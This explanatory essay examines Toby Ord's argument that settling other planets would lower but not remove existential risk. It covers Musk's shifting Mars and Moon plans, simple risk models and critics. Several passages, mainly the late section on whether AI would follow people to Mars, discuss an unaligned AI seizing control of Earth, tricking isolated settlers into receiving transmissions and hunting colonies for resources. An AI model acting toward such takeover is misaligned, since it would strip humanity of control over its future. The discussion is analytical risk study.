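# Toby Ord on settling other planets as insurance against existential risk

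## The argument for a second planet as insurance

One of the oldest arguments for space settlement, the founding of permanent human communities beyond Earth, is that if humans lived on more than one planet, a disaster that killed everyone on one of them would not end the species. Its best-known advocate today is Elon Musk, who founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses the argument in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about the dangers that could end or permanently ruin humanity's future. Ord agrees that settlements on other planets would help against some of these dangers, but denies that they would make humanity safe.

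An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, such as a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover or a tyranny that never ends. A war that killed half the people alive would not be an existential catastrophe if the other half rebuilt civilisation.

A self-sustaining settlement is an off-world community that could survive and grow if supplies from Earth stopped for good. The International Space Station falls far short of this. If cargo flights ended and the crew could not come home, they would die when their supplies ran out. A Martian base of a few hundred people would probably die out too, though it would take longer.

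### A spare for the Earth

Earth is what engineers call a single point of failure, a part whose breakdown brings down the whole system. Every human community depends on it, and some events could kill everyone on it or leave the survivors unable to recover. The usual remedy is a spare, and a self-sustaining population on a second planet would serve as one. It would preserve people, knowledge and industry through such an event, and could later resettle Earth.

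The argument is attractive because it does not depend on knowing what the disaster will be. A system for deflecting asteroids does nothing about a pandemic, and nobody can design a defence against an unforeseen danger. A second population protects against any disaster that stays on one planet.

In a simple model, most of the benefit of a second planet comes from being able to resettle either planet after a disaster. Suppose that each inhabited planet has a one-in-ten chance of losing all its people in any given century, and that the risks are independent, so a disaster on one planet makes a disaster on the other no more likely. Humanity on Earth alone would then last ten centuries on average. Adding a second planet raises the average only to about fifteen centuries if nobody resettles an emptied planet, because the survivors then have only one planet. If the survivors always resettle it before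 the next century begins, extinction requires disasters on both planets in the same century. The chance of that is one in a hundred, so the average rises to a hundred centuries.

The figures are invented, but most of the gain would come from resettling even if they were different. A Martian town that could barely feed itself would therefore provide much less insurance than one with people and rockets to spare.

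"Insurance" is also a slightly misleading word. An ordinary policy compensates the person who suffers the loss, but a settlement on Mars would do nothing for the eight billion people on Earth. It is more like a backup copy. Its value therefore depends on how much one cares whether humanity continues, over and above what happens to the people now alive. Ord cares about that a great deal, and his disagreement with the argument is not about its goal.

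Waiting until settlement is cheap would be a gamble because the chance to settle another planet may not last, even though an asteroid large enough to end civilisation is very unlikely to arrive this century. A settlement would take decades of heavy spending by a rich and technically advanced society, and a war or a long economic decline could put that out of reach without killing everybody. Societies also lose interest. Twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody has done so since.

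### From Clarke to Musk

The idea is much older than SpaceX. The British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke used it in "Rescue Party" (1946), in which aliens come to save a few humans before the Sun explodes and find that everyone has already left in a fleet of rockets. In his novel *The Songs of Distant Earth* (1986), humans facing the same fate send out ships to found colonies around other stars. The Sun is not the kind of star that explodes, but the same reasoning applies to real dangers. In 2001 Clarke repeated a joke by the novelist Larry Niven that the dinosaurs died out because they had no space programme.

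The physicist Stephen Hawking made the argument outside fiction. In 2001 he told a newspaper that he did not expect humanity to survive another thousand years unless it spread into space. In a 2010 interview he compared staying on Earth to keeping all one's eggs in one basket. He made his boldest claim in a 2006 BBC interview, where he named asteroid impact and nuclear war as threats and said that once there were independent colonies, "our future should be safe".

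Musk has made the case many times since. At a space congress in Mexico in 2016 he presented humanity with two paths, one of which was to stay on Earth and wait for an eventual extinction event. The dangers he names have varied with the occasion:

- **World war.** In 2018 he said that he wanted a "seed" of civilisation elsewhere in case of a third world war, to bring civilisation back and shorten the dark age that followed.
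- **Asteroids.** He has warned that a big rock will hit the Earth sooner or later.
- **Technological decline.** In a 2017 talk he argued that technology gets worse unless many people work hard to improve it. His example was American spaceflight, which went from Moon landings to a shuttle that could reach only low orbit, and then to no crewed launches at all.
- **The Sun.** It is slowly brightening and will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, though not for hundreds of millions of years.
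- **AI.** He once described Mars as a bolt-hole in case AI turned on humanity, to which Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind objected that the AI would follow people there.

The Sun is certain to brighten, but that gives no reason to hurry. War and technological decline do give a reason, because either could prevent humanity from settling another planet as well as cause the harm that settlement is meant to insure against.

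Musk thinks a Mars settlement provides insurance only if it can survive without Earth. In 2020 he told the Mars Society, an American group that campaigns for settlement, that the test is whether Mars would die out if the ships from Earth stopped coming for any reason. He has compared a colony that lacks a single essential to sailors on a long voyage who have everything except vitamin C. In 2016 he estimated that a self-sustaining settlement would need about a million people and take 40 to 100 years from the first ship. By his standard, landing people on Mars would not be enough, and neither would building a town of ten thousand that still imported its medicines or microchips.

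### The Moon first

For most of SpaceX's history, Mars was to be the second planet. On 8 February 2026, Musk announced on X that the company had already shifted its focus to building a "self-growing city" on the Moon. He said this could potentially take less than ten years, compared with more than twenty for Mars. The Space Review remarked that most people had been unaware of the shift. Not long before, Musk had been promising five uncrewed flights to Mars in 2026 and the first crewed ones in 2028, according to the SpacePolicyOnline article *Musk Embraces the Moon*. All these plans use Starship, SpaceX's very large reusable rocket.

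Musk justified the change with the insurance argument. Reuters' *SpaceX Backburners Mars Expedition for Self-Growing Moon City* (2026) quotes him as writing that "the overriding priority is securing the future of civilization and the Moon is faster". He still intended to start on a Mars city within five to seven years. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Abandons Mars Priority* reproduces the reasoning about speed. Ships can leave for Mars only once every 26 months and take six months to arrive, whereas they can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two days. That gives nearly eighty chances to launch to the Moon, and to learn from what went wrong, for every chance to launch to Mars.

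The change of plan to a Moon city could bring protection sooner, but it is less clear that the city would protect against as many dangers. In 2018 Musk preferred Mars to the Moon because he thought a base farther from Earth was more likely to survive a war. A city two days away is easier to supply, but it is also easier to hit with a missile, and an infected traveller could arrive before showing symptoms. A Moon city would protect well against an asteroid striking the Earth. It would offer no protection against the brightening Sun, since the Moon is as close to the Sun as the Earth is.

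Musk's target dates have kept changing. In July 2026 he hoped to take as many as tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years. He conceded that this figure was rather outrageous when only a dozen or so people had ever been there (Folk, 2026, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*). TMTPost's *马斯克绘太空蓝图* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the same remarks, adds that he expected the Moon city to be self-sufficient, with people on Mars within five years and the first cargo on its way to both places by the end of 2026.

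By December, Musk was more cautious. According to Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026), he now hopes to land Starship on the Moon in late 2028 and on Mars in five to six years. The Mars ship would carry no crew, for safety reasons, although in July he had given the same period for landing people there.

Starship has made progress since then. It reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026 and delivered satellites, although SpaceX cut the flight short as a precaution (AP, *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time*, 2026). It has not yet demonstrated everything that a Moon or Mars mission would require (Jones, *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, 2026).

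### The insurance argument in a share prospectus

SpaceX made the insurance argument prominently in the preliminary prospectus for its first public share sale, in June 2026. The prospectus is part of *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which SpaceX filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 3 June. The company writes that life on one planet exposes humanity to existential threats that are "unpredictable and uncontrollable on a ...", and that moving beyond Earth would ensure "species-level redundancy". Like Niven, it cites the dinosaurs as a warning: "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs."

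The passage does not present AI as one of those threats. SpaceX merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026, and according to the prospectus, AI makes the mission more urgent because it could speed up space exploration. The prospectus also describes the Moon as a "stepping stone" to Mars, a place to test sealed ecosystems and long-term habitats, and a site for factories making AI satellites. Kovac's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* reports that Musk was promoting those factories to investors in August. SpaceX expects to make most of each satellite's mass from lunar material but to ship the chips from Earth, so this lunar industry would not pass Musk's test.

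The prospectus also says that the board granted Musk one billion restricted shares as pay in January 2026. They would be worth $135 billion at the offering price. The shares vest in fifteen portions as the company's market value passes targets from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion, but no portion vests until SpaceX has also established "a permanent human colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants". Musk must still be working for the company at that point, though he may vote the shares in the meantime.

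As the prospectus describes it, the award depends on the colony being permanent and having a million people, not on whether it could survive without Earth. A million is Musk's own estimate of what self-sufficiency requires, so the condition looks like an attempt to write the insurance argument into a contract. However, a city of that size that relied on regular deliveries from Earth would apparently qualify.

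It is hard to judge how much of this is a plan and how much is advertising. Fortune (2026) suggested that the award may have served partly to generate excitement about the share sale, and noted that SpaceX gave no timeline for the colony, although it was aiming for uncrewed cargo flights to Mars as early as 2028. SpaceX itself warns investors that its lunar and Martian projects rely on technologies that are unproven "or technologies that do not exist", and that their timing "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

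### Safer, or safe

People use "insurance" to mean two different claims. The more modest one is that a self-sustaining settlement would lower existential risk. It requires only that some disasters that could wipe out humanity on Earth would spare the settlement, and that the settlement exists before one of them happens. Musk made a claim of this kind in his remark about shortening a dark age, as did SpaceX when it wrote in its prospectus of "contributing to the safeguards of humanity's future against existential risk".

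Hawking makes the strong claim that with independent colonies our future should be safe. The arithmetic of the two planets supports this only if disasters strike each planet separately. In that case, a third planet would cut the one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction to one in a thousand, and a fourth would cut it to one in ten thousand. But more planets do not reduce a danger that would reach all of them, so if even one such danger is large, humanity could settle a hundred planets and still not be safe.

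## What Ord says in The Precipice

Ord devotes only four paragraphs, in chapter 7, to answering the claim that settling other planets would make humanity safe. His answer relies on earlier chapters, where he argues that humans now pose a far greater danger to humanity than nature does.

Ord wrote *The Precipice* (2020) at Oxford University, where he specialised in ethics. His earlier work was on global health and poverty. He founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and helped start effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to look for the best ways to do good. He writes in the book that he came to the subject of humanity's long-term future "only reluctantly", because the suffering of people alive now seemed more urgent.

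### Two thousand centuries

Ord estimates the natural risk of extinction from how long humanity has survived. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had had even a 1 per cent chance of ending the species each century, its chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. The true risk must therefore be much lower. Ord told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, that the record suggests a risk below one in 2,000 per century. His own best guess is one in 10,000. That would let humanity last about a million years, which is typical for a species, as he explained in Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *How can we save the world?* (2021).

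Ord grants that this reasoning works best for extinction, as Aird (2020) notes in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. People had no civilisation to lose for most of those centuries, so their survival is poor evidence about whether a civilisation would recover from a collapse.

Humanity has no comparable record of surviving dangers of its own making. Ord says human-made threats overtook natural ones with the first atomic bomb. He puts the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse during the twentieth century at about one in a hundred, and the existential risk in this century at about one in six. He expects the risk to continue rising if humanity's power keeps growing faster than its wisdom. He calls this period "the Precipice" and thinks it can last only a few centuries, because humanity will either reduce the risk or fall victim to it.

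### The odds for the next hundred years

The figure of one in six is the total of a table in chapter 6, where Ord gives his best guess for each danger over the next hundred years:

| Danger | Chance of an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
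| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

The rows add up to slightly more than one in six because the estimates are round numbers. Naturally arising pandemics have their own row because Ord does not class them as purely natural. Air travel helps disease spread, and modern medicine helps stop it. The "other" human-made risks include lasting dystopias, nanotechnology, radical scientific experiments, and aliens. They also include a risk from space travel itself, that explorers will bring home microbes from other planets.

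Ord puts the chance that an asteroid or comet will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at only about one in a million. Astronomers have found nearly all the asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs, and none of those is on course to hit the Earth in that time.

Ord explained the two largest named risks, engineered disease and AI, to Wiblin and colleagues. A natural disease evolves to spread, and killing its hosts helps only insofar as it increases that spread, whereas someone who engineers a disease may be trying to kill as many people as possible, perhaps everyone. For AI, he thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 per cent chance that they would then lose control of their future. Multiplying these gives his one in ten estimate for AI.

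Ord also said that his one in six estimate assumes people will take these risks more seriously as the technologies mature and near misses frighten them. If the world carried on mostly ignoring the dangers, he would put the risk at about one in three. His AI estimate includes this optimism too, since he assumed a serious effort to make AI safe (McAleese 2022, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*).

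Ord offers the figures as his own judgement and says each could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird finds even that margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject, and thinks it may still be appropriate to be uncertain about the order of magnitude after years of research. Aird also finds it unclear what the AI figure covers. Ord concentrates on an AI that seizes control for itself, but he also mentions a gradual handover of power to machines and people who deliberately misuse powerful systems. Which of these he was counting matters for settlement, because a dictator with an obedient AI might leave a Mars settlement alone.

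The estimates are also several years old. Nearly four years after the book was published, Ord judged in *The Precipice Revisited* that the existential risk from climate change had fallen, because the worst emissions paths now looked unlikely and scientists had narrowed the range of expected warming. He thought the nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race.

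### Low, and staying low

Ord's aim is what he calls existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". If humanity cut the risk to 1 per cent per century and held it there, it would last a hundred centuries on average. Ord told Clearer Thinking that this is much less time than humanity has already survived. To have a good chance of lasting indefinitely, humanity would have to keep reducing the risk. If the risk were 1 per cent this century and halved in every later century, the total risk over the whole future would be only about 2 per cent.

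The essay *What is existential security?* interprets Ord as concerned with the total risk across all time, and gives reasons why the risk might keep falling without ever-increasing effort. Institutions and knowledge that people build now would continue to protect their descendants. There may also be a limited number of dangerous technologies to invent.

In chapter 7, under the heading "Security Among the Stars?", Ord considers whether spreading to more and more planets would protect humanity from existential risk.

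### The four paragraphs

Ord begins with the familiar thought that all our eggs are in one basket, and asks whether settling other planets would bring existential security. He grants that the idea is based on "an important statistical truth". If the number of settlements kept growing, humanity could fail only by losing all of them, and a disaster at one didn't make disasters at the others more likely, then humanity would have a good chance of surviving indefinitely.

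The number of planets has to keep growing for humanity to have a good chance of surviving indefinitely. In the earlier model, where each planet faces a one-in-ten risk per century, humanity still dies out eventually if it stays on two planets. If it starts with one planet and adds another every century, the chance of losing them all is one in ten in the first century, one in a hundred in the second, one in a thousand in the third, and so on. Humanity then has about an 89 per cent chance of never dying out, so on these assumptions Hawking was nearly right.

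Ord objects to the assumption that the risks to different planets are independent. He names four dangers that are correlated across planets: disease, war, tyranny, and the permanent locking in of bad values. If one of these struck one planet, he writes, it would be "somewhat more likely" to strike the others. He does not say how, but ships could carry an infection, for example, and settlers could bring Earth's worst ideas with them or take sides in a war there.

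He then names unaligned AI and vacuum collapse as dangers that are "almost completely correlated". He does not argue the point about AI in the passage, but chapter 1 suggests why he believes it. People control the Earth because of their mental abilities, and a more capable AI could take that control from them. If people could reach Mars, presumably such an AI could too.

Vacuum collapse is a hypothetical event in physics. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If a small region dropped into a lower state, the change would spread outwards at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Nobody could see it coming, because no warning can travel faster than light. If it began on Earth, it would reach Mars between three and twenty-two minutes later.

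There is some evidence that such collapses are rare, even though nobody could survive to observe one. Ord described this evidence to Clearer Thinking, crediting the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark. Intelligent life could apparently have evolved on Earth 100 million years earlier than it did. If collapses were common, few places would survive long past the earliest date at which observers could evolve, so almost all observers would find themselves near that date. Humanity's rather late arrival therefore counts against a high rate of collapse.

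Ord adds that some undiscovered dangers would presumably be correlated across planets as well. So a second planet may protect less well against unforeseen disasters than its advocates hope.

Ord concludes that settlement is "helpful for achieving existential security", because it would eliminate the uncorrelated risks, but "by no means sufficient". Humanity would still have to deal with existential risk directly, by making the protection of its future a central priority.

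Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, reads Ord as calling settlement insufficient rather than useless, but doubts that unaligned AI would spread between worlds as surely as vacuum collapse. Ord's list also includes risks that are less certain to reach every planet. He puts disease in the "somewhat more likely" group, well below AI.

One of Ord's own sentences makes this second misreading more likely. He writes that the insurance argument "only applies to risks that are statistically independent", which is too strict. In the two-planet model, the chance of losing both planets in the same century was one in a hundred, compared with one in ten for a single planet. If a disaster on one planet raises the chance on the other to one in two, the chance of losing both rises to one in twenty. The second planet is then a much poorer safeguard, but it still halves the danger.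 The protection disappears only if disaster on one planet makes disaster on the other certain. Ord's conclusion still holds, because it requires only that some large risks would reach nearly everyone. But settlement would help with more of the dangers on his list than his sentence implies.

### The same view in 2017

Ord held this view before the book came out. In *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, a podcast interview for the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2017) brought up the people who hope to make humanity safer by colonising Mars. Ord replied that it was a mistake to present settlement as a solution, partly because shelters on Earth would reduce the risk more cheaply and partly because of correlation.

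With enough inhabited planets, he said, the uncorrelated risks "would basically go away". But a single terrible ideology, or a single war with catastrophic weapons, might affect all of the planets, and even a galaxy of worlds would not offer much protection from that. Humanity would need a civilisation unified enough never to go to war with itself.

Ord therefore saw coordination between countries as the remedy. He hoped that young people who took these risks seriously would become diplomats and officials, and that the governments of several UN Security Council members might one day take the risks seriously too. He also wanted such people to be in place the next time countries were eager to create new global institutions, as they were in the late 1940s.

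Ord's examples in this answer were ideology and war. He did not mention AI, although earlier in the interview he had named it as the technology that troubled him most. In the book, he puts war among the partly correlated risks, and unaligned AI and vacuum collapse become the clearest cases of correlated risk. This makes his argument harder to answer, because settlers might stay out of a war between countries on Earth but could not escape a vacuum collapse.

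Unifying a civilisation enough to prevent war between planets would also make it easier for tyranny or bad values to spread to all of them, a difficulty Ord did not raise in his answer. Settlements that stayed apart would be safer from a shared tyranny, but nothing would stop them from fighting. Ord counts both war and tyranny among the correlated risks, so he would need a form of unity that prevents war without making tyranny more likely.

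Ord nonetheless told Wiblin that he was "very excited about spreading beyond Earth in the long-term future". In the chapter 7 passage, he calls becoming a multi-planetary species an inspirational project, and perhaps a necessary step in achieving humanity's potential. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast interview about the book, he said that ships able to cross about seven light years at a time could settle the whole galaxy by going from star to star. Some of its stars will still be burning in ten trillion years. He is less worried than Musk about the brightening Sun, because shading the Earth slightly, and gradually more as the Sun brightens, could keep the planet habitable for billions of years longer.

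### What Ord says about timing

In "Security Among the Stars?", Ord considers what settling other planets would achieve if humanity managed it, and gives no deadline for doing so. He does not raise an obvious objection to Musk's plan, that a self-sustaining settlement would come too late, after this century's dangers had passed or struck.

In chapter 1, Ord discusses how long it might take to reach other stars. He knows of no fundamental obstacle and thinks the main impediment is the time needed to learn how. The Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years, and he expects humanity to need far less than that. He told the Future of Life Institute that the hardest part would probably be surviving long enough to try. Ord also believes that the Precipice will last only a few centuries. But a town on Mars is a much easier project than a voyage to another star, and he does not conclude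 that it would come too late to help.

At the end of the 2017 interview, Ord told Wiblin that humanity would probably get through its present dangers, reach a safe position and reflect at length on what kind of future it wanted, and that this would probably lead it to spread beyond the Earth. In this rough order, safety comes before any large-scale settlement, though he did not rule out a smaller settlement sooner.

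Ord came closest to the objection in his answer about Mars, where he compared a colony there with a shelter in a desert on Earth. He cited the colony's expense and "how long it would take" to establish as disadvantages, but he did not say that it would be ready too late to be useful.

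## How much of the risk would reach every planet

Ord does not estimate how much of their risk planets would share. The value of a second planet depends heavily on what he means by "somewhat more likely" for disease, war, tyranny and bad values, and by "almost completely correlated" for AI.

### Enough planets to last for ever

If each of *n* planets has a chance *p* of losing all its people in a given century, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing every planet in the same century is *p*ⁿ. Humanity must keep adding planets to have any chance of lasting forever, but it can add them very slowly. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) proved this for copies of anything, assuming that the survivors quickly replace lost copies. Logarithmic growth in the number of copies over time is enough if the base of the logarithm is smaller than 1/*p*.

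Suppose *p* is one in ten, and humanity settles its second planet in the 5th century, its third in the 25th, its fourth in the 125th and so on. Each stage lasts five times as long as the one before, but the risk per century is a tenth as high, so each stage is only about half as dangerous as the last. Humanity then has about a 44 per cent chance of never dying out, and after a hundred million years it needs only nine planets. If each stage lasted ten times as long as the one before, the extra time would cancel the lower risk. Humanity would have roughly a 40 per cent chance of surviving each of an endless series of stages, so it would certainly die out eventually.

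This result weakens only slightly if some planets share risks. If five planets out of ten always survived or perished together, Sandberg and Armstrong's formula implies that the ten would protect humanity as well as six independent ones. Dangers that strike every planet at once are a bigger problem, and Sandberg and Armstrong expect them to dominate in practice.

Let *c* be the chance per century of a disaster that reaches every planet. Humanity then dies out in a given century with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ, because either the shared disaster happens or it does not and all *n* planets fail separately. This risk never falls below *c*, however many planets there are. If *c* is 1 per cent and *p* is still 10 per cent, the risk is 10.9 per cent with one planet, 2 per cent with two and 1.1 per cent with three, and a fourth planet makes almost no difference. Even with a thousand planets,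 humanity would last only a hundred centuries on average. To lower the risk further, people would have to reduce *c*, as Ord urges.

### Two planets and Ord's odds

The following rough calculation uses Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, though he did not make it himself. It assumes that a self-sustaining settlement on a second planet exists from the start of that period and faces the same risks as the Earth. It also treats each risk in his table as either wholly shared between the planets or wholly independent. Taken together, his listed risks come to about 17.8 per cent.

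| Dangers that would reach both planets | Chance of losing both |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2% |
| Unaligned AI only | 10.7% |
| AI, unforeseen and other human-made risks | 14.9% |
| All of these and engineered pandemics | 17.6% |
| For comparison: Earth alone | 17.8% |

A second planet removes two-fifths of the risk if AI is the only shared danger, but hardly any if all the large human-made risks are shared. Ord's view lies somewhere between these cases, since he regards disease as only partly correlated between planets. Some of the uncertainty can't be removed, because nobody can say whether an unforeseen danger would cross from one planet to another.

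The calculation assumes that every catastrophe empties a planet, which is a serious simplification because an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. If a lasting tyranny took over the Earth but left Mars free, humanity might still have a good future on Mars, but the Martians could hardly resettle an Earth that was still populated and defended. The same would be true if a hostile AI controlled the Earth. Most of the long-term benefit of a second planet came from resettling, so these disasters would destroy much of that benefit even if they never spread beyond the Earth.

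The calculation also leaves out rescue. Anders Sandberg, who wrote the paper on backup copies with Armstrong, notes in *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on an Oxford University ethics blog, that if a disaster ended civilisation on one world, people on the other could send relief. Mars might therefore stop a collapse on Earth from becoming permanent. On the other hand, the calculation gives both planets the same odds, although a young settlement in sealed habitats would be easier to destroy than the Earth.

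### Would AI follow people to Mars?

Demis Hassabis told Elon Musk in 2012 that AI would follow people to Mars. They were talking in the canteen of SpaceX's rocket factory, and accounts of the conversation differ. In *The Control Key* (Isaacson, 2023), Musk explains that Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation, and Hassabis tells him to add AI to the list. In FA Magazine's version, Musk raised the danger of AI himself when he called Mars a bolt-hole. According to a New York Times account quoted by Gizmodo, Musk had never considered that AI might follow, and the idea left him speechless. He invested in Hassabis's company soon afterwards.

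The investor Peter Thiel claimed in 2025 that the remark eventually led Musk to stop believing in Mars. Thiel said this happened in 2024, after Musk concluded that "the socialist US government, the woke AI" would follow settlers there. That worry is more about politics than extinction. But UnHerd (2025), which reported Thiel's claim, noted that only a month earlier Musk had publicly called settling Mars essential to the long-term survival of civilisation.

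Hassabis's quip has an argument behind it. An AI that defeated humanity on Earth would have overcome eight billion people on a planet where they can breathe the air. A settlement on Mars would have far fewer people, and they would die if their machines failed. One reader of Rendall's essay added that distance would help little, since today's spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Sending a machine to kill settlers is also much easier than sending the settlers, because the machine needs no food or air.

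Rendall accepts that AI could spread between worlds as information, at the speed of light, but points out that someone has to receive the transmission. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, or specifically to preserve humanity, and would cut off contact. He admits that they could not enforce this perfectly, since even the totalitarian states of the twentieth century could not stop everyone from listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligent AI might be very good at tricking people into tuning in. But he thinks a few settlements might succeed, perhaps with advanced AI of their own to guard them, and that a few would be enough to preserve humanity.

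A settlement with its own superintelligent guard would have to solve the problem it had fled. Rendall also suggests that some settlements might give up modern technology, or lose it in a disaster, and survive for a long time in Neolithic conditions. That could work on a planet with air, water and soil suited to humans. On Mars, people without modern technology would die within minutes, and nowhere else in the solar system, apart from Earth, is any better.

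Cutting off contact would not stop a physical attack. Rendall replies that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down a few hermits on distant worlds, and that settlers who saw a probe coming would have time to prepare. His critic answered with the example of the Sentinelese, an isolated people in the Indian Ocean. The usual reason given for why an AI would kill them is that it might want all the resources it could get, but then it would want a remote colony's resources too. An AI with no reason to attack the colony might also have no reason to attack the Sentinelese, in which case humanity would survive on Earth without a colony on Mars.

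This reply is strong but not conclusive. An AI might kill everyone on Earth because they were in its way, and have no immediate use for Mars. But the settlers would then be the only people left who could build a rival AI, which would give the first AI a reason to stop them.

The astronomer Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, is more hopeful about settling other planets. He suggests that nobody has detected alien civilisations because AI may destroy them before they can settle a second planet. He argues that a species with several widely separated outposts would be harder to wipe out. If AI destroyed one outpost, the others might survive and learn from its mistake. They could also test advanced AI in isolation, without risking everyone at once.

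This assumes that the AI would stay where it was, but Garrett says later in the paper that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. His idea works better for another disaster he describes, in which armed forces hand decisions to AI and the speed of those decisions turns a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys people and machines alike. No AI would be left to spread to other planets, and a settlement that had stayed out of the war could learn from it.

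"Almost completely correlated" therefore seems about right for an AI that seizes control of the Earth, but too strong as a description of all the disasters AI might cause. This matters because AI makes up so much of Ord's total risk. If half of the AI risk were confined to one planet, the chance of losing both planets would fall from 17.6 to about 13.3 per cent, even if all the other large human-made risks were shared.

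### Risks that might stop at one planet

A tyranny on Earth would make one on Mars more likely, since a regime with rockets could send troops or back sympathisers there. But it would still have to conquer a second planet or win it over, so Mars would offer at least some chance of escape.

Whether a pandemic would reach Mars depends largely on how it starts. If a laboratory accidentally released a lethal germ, the journey to Mars would take several months, so an infected crew would have time to fall ill on the way and the settlers would have time to turn the ship away. Sandberg calls spacecraft "natural quarantines" for this reason. Attackers trying to kill everyone could plan around the delay, for instance by hiding the germ in cargo or releasing it on both planets. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics covers both accidents and attacks, so the share of that risk that would reach Mars depends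 on how likely each is.

Sandberg was replying to The Economist, which had dismissed Musk's fear of extinction as "claptrap". He argues that a threat able to destroy only one world would no longer be existential if people lived on two, and that the total risk would be "at least halved" if the risk per year stayed the same. He grants that some risks would be joint, since a malevolent AI or an alien invasion would be unlikely to leave one world alone. On Ord's figures, the risk from AI alone is large enough that a second world would not halve the total.

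But Sandberg also claims, more modestly, that removing the single-planet risks would be well worthwhile even if settlement did nothing about the joint ones, and that claim still holds. In the least favourable case in the table, the second planet lowers the risk by only about a quarter of a percentage point, but that is some 26 times Ord's estimate for all natural risks. Nearly all of the reduction comes from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, which the calculation treats as confined to one planet.

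Christopher Lankhof assessed each danger separately in *Security Among The Stars*, a 2022 essay he wrote on a research fellowship with the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative. His conclusion is close to Ord's. Spreading to other planets would immediately reduce some hazards, such as supervolcanic eruptions, but would leave the danger from rogue AI unchanged. He adds that a disaster elsewhere can destroy a settlement that relies on supplies from the place that was struck.

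Lankhof therefore treats the correlation between planets as something people could partly control, by building settlements so that a failure in one did not bring down the next. But he sees a trade-off between making a settlement profitable and making it secure. Trade would help to support a settlement, but it would also make it more dependent on Earth and bring more ships that might carry disease. Rendall's hermits, who cut themselves off entirely, would avoid these dangers, but they would have to make everything themselves. They would also be poorly placed to send relief to Earth, or even to know that Earth needed it.

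### Settlement and the time of perils

Rendall wrote his essay in reply to the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that settling space would make humanity safe enough to support an argument many longtermists make. Longtermists hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and they often want to prioritize reducing existential risk because so many future lives depend on it. Thorstad objects that the higher the risk, the shorter humanity's future is likely to be, and so the less there is to gain by preventing any one catastrophe. The longtermists' argument could still hold if humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall sharply and stay low. Thorstad thinks this unlikely, and does not believe settling space would bring it about.

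If the 17.8 per cent risk from Ord's figures recurred every century, humanity would last fewer than six centuries on average. A second planet would raise that to about nine centuries if AI were the only shared danger and survivors always resettled a lost planet. Settling Mars would not bring the risk anywhere near one in 10,000 per century, the level at which humanity could expect to last as long as a typical species.

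Rendall is thinking of the best-protected of many settlements. If even a small minority survived indefinitely, humanity would have an enormous future. He also objects that Thorstad sets the effects of AI aside. But his answer relies on isolation protecting settlements from AI, which looks doubtful within the solar system.

Having many settlements might also create danger. Another reader of the essay argued that some technologies, such as self-replicating machines or a way of triggering vacuum collapse, might threaten the whole galaxy if a single settlement developed them. In that case *c* would rise with the number of planets. Suppose that each planet has its usual one-in-ten chance of losing its people each century, and also a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting off something that kills everyone everywhere. Three planets would then be safest, with about a 0.4 per cent risk of losing everyone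 each century. With ten planets the risk would be about 1 per cent, almost all of it from the chance that one of them sets off such a disaster.

### War between planets

The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks that settling other planets would create a new danger that could reach all of them, war between worlds. In a passage that Rendall quotes, he writes that until ships become much faster, the solar system will be "like the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". He also warns that giant lasers might one day strike across the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles now cross the Earth.

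Rendall answers that hydrogen bombs matter less if the islands are too far apart for anyone to deliver them, or if delivery takes so long that the target can prepare. Distance also removes reasons to fight. He suggests that Bolivia and Bhutan don't go to war because they have so little to do with each other. A reader pointed him to an estimate that lasers would be effective only up to about one light second against a target able to react. Mars is always at least three light minutes from Earth, but the Moon is only slightly more than one light second away.

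Rendall compares the planets to Europe and the Americas when the voyage between them made war difficult and pointless. The comparison is awkward for him because Europeans conquered most of the Americas once they could cross reliably, even though the voyage still took weeks or months. A Martian settlement would presumably start with far fewer people and weapons than Earth.

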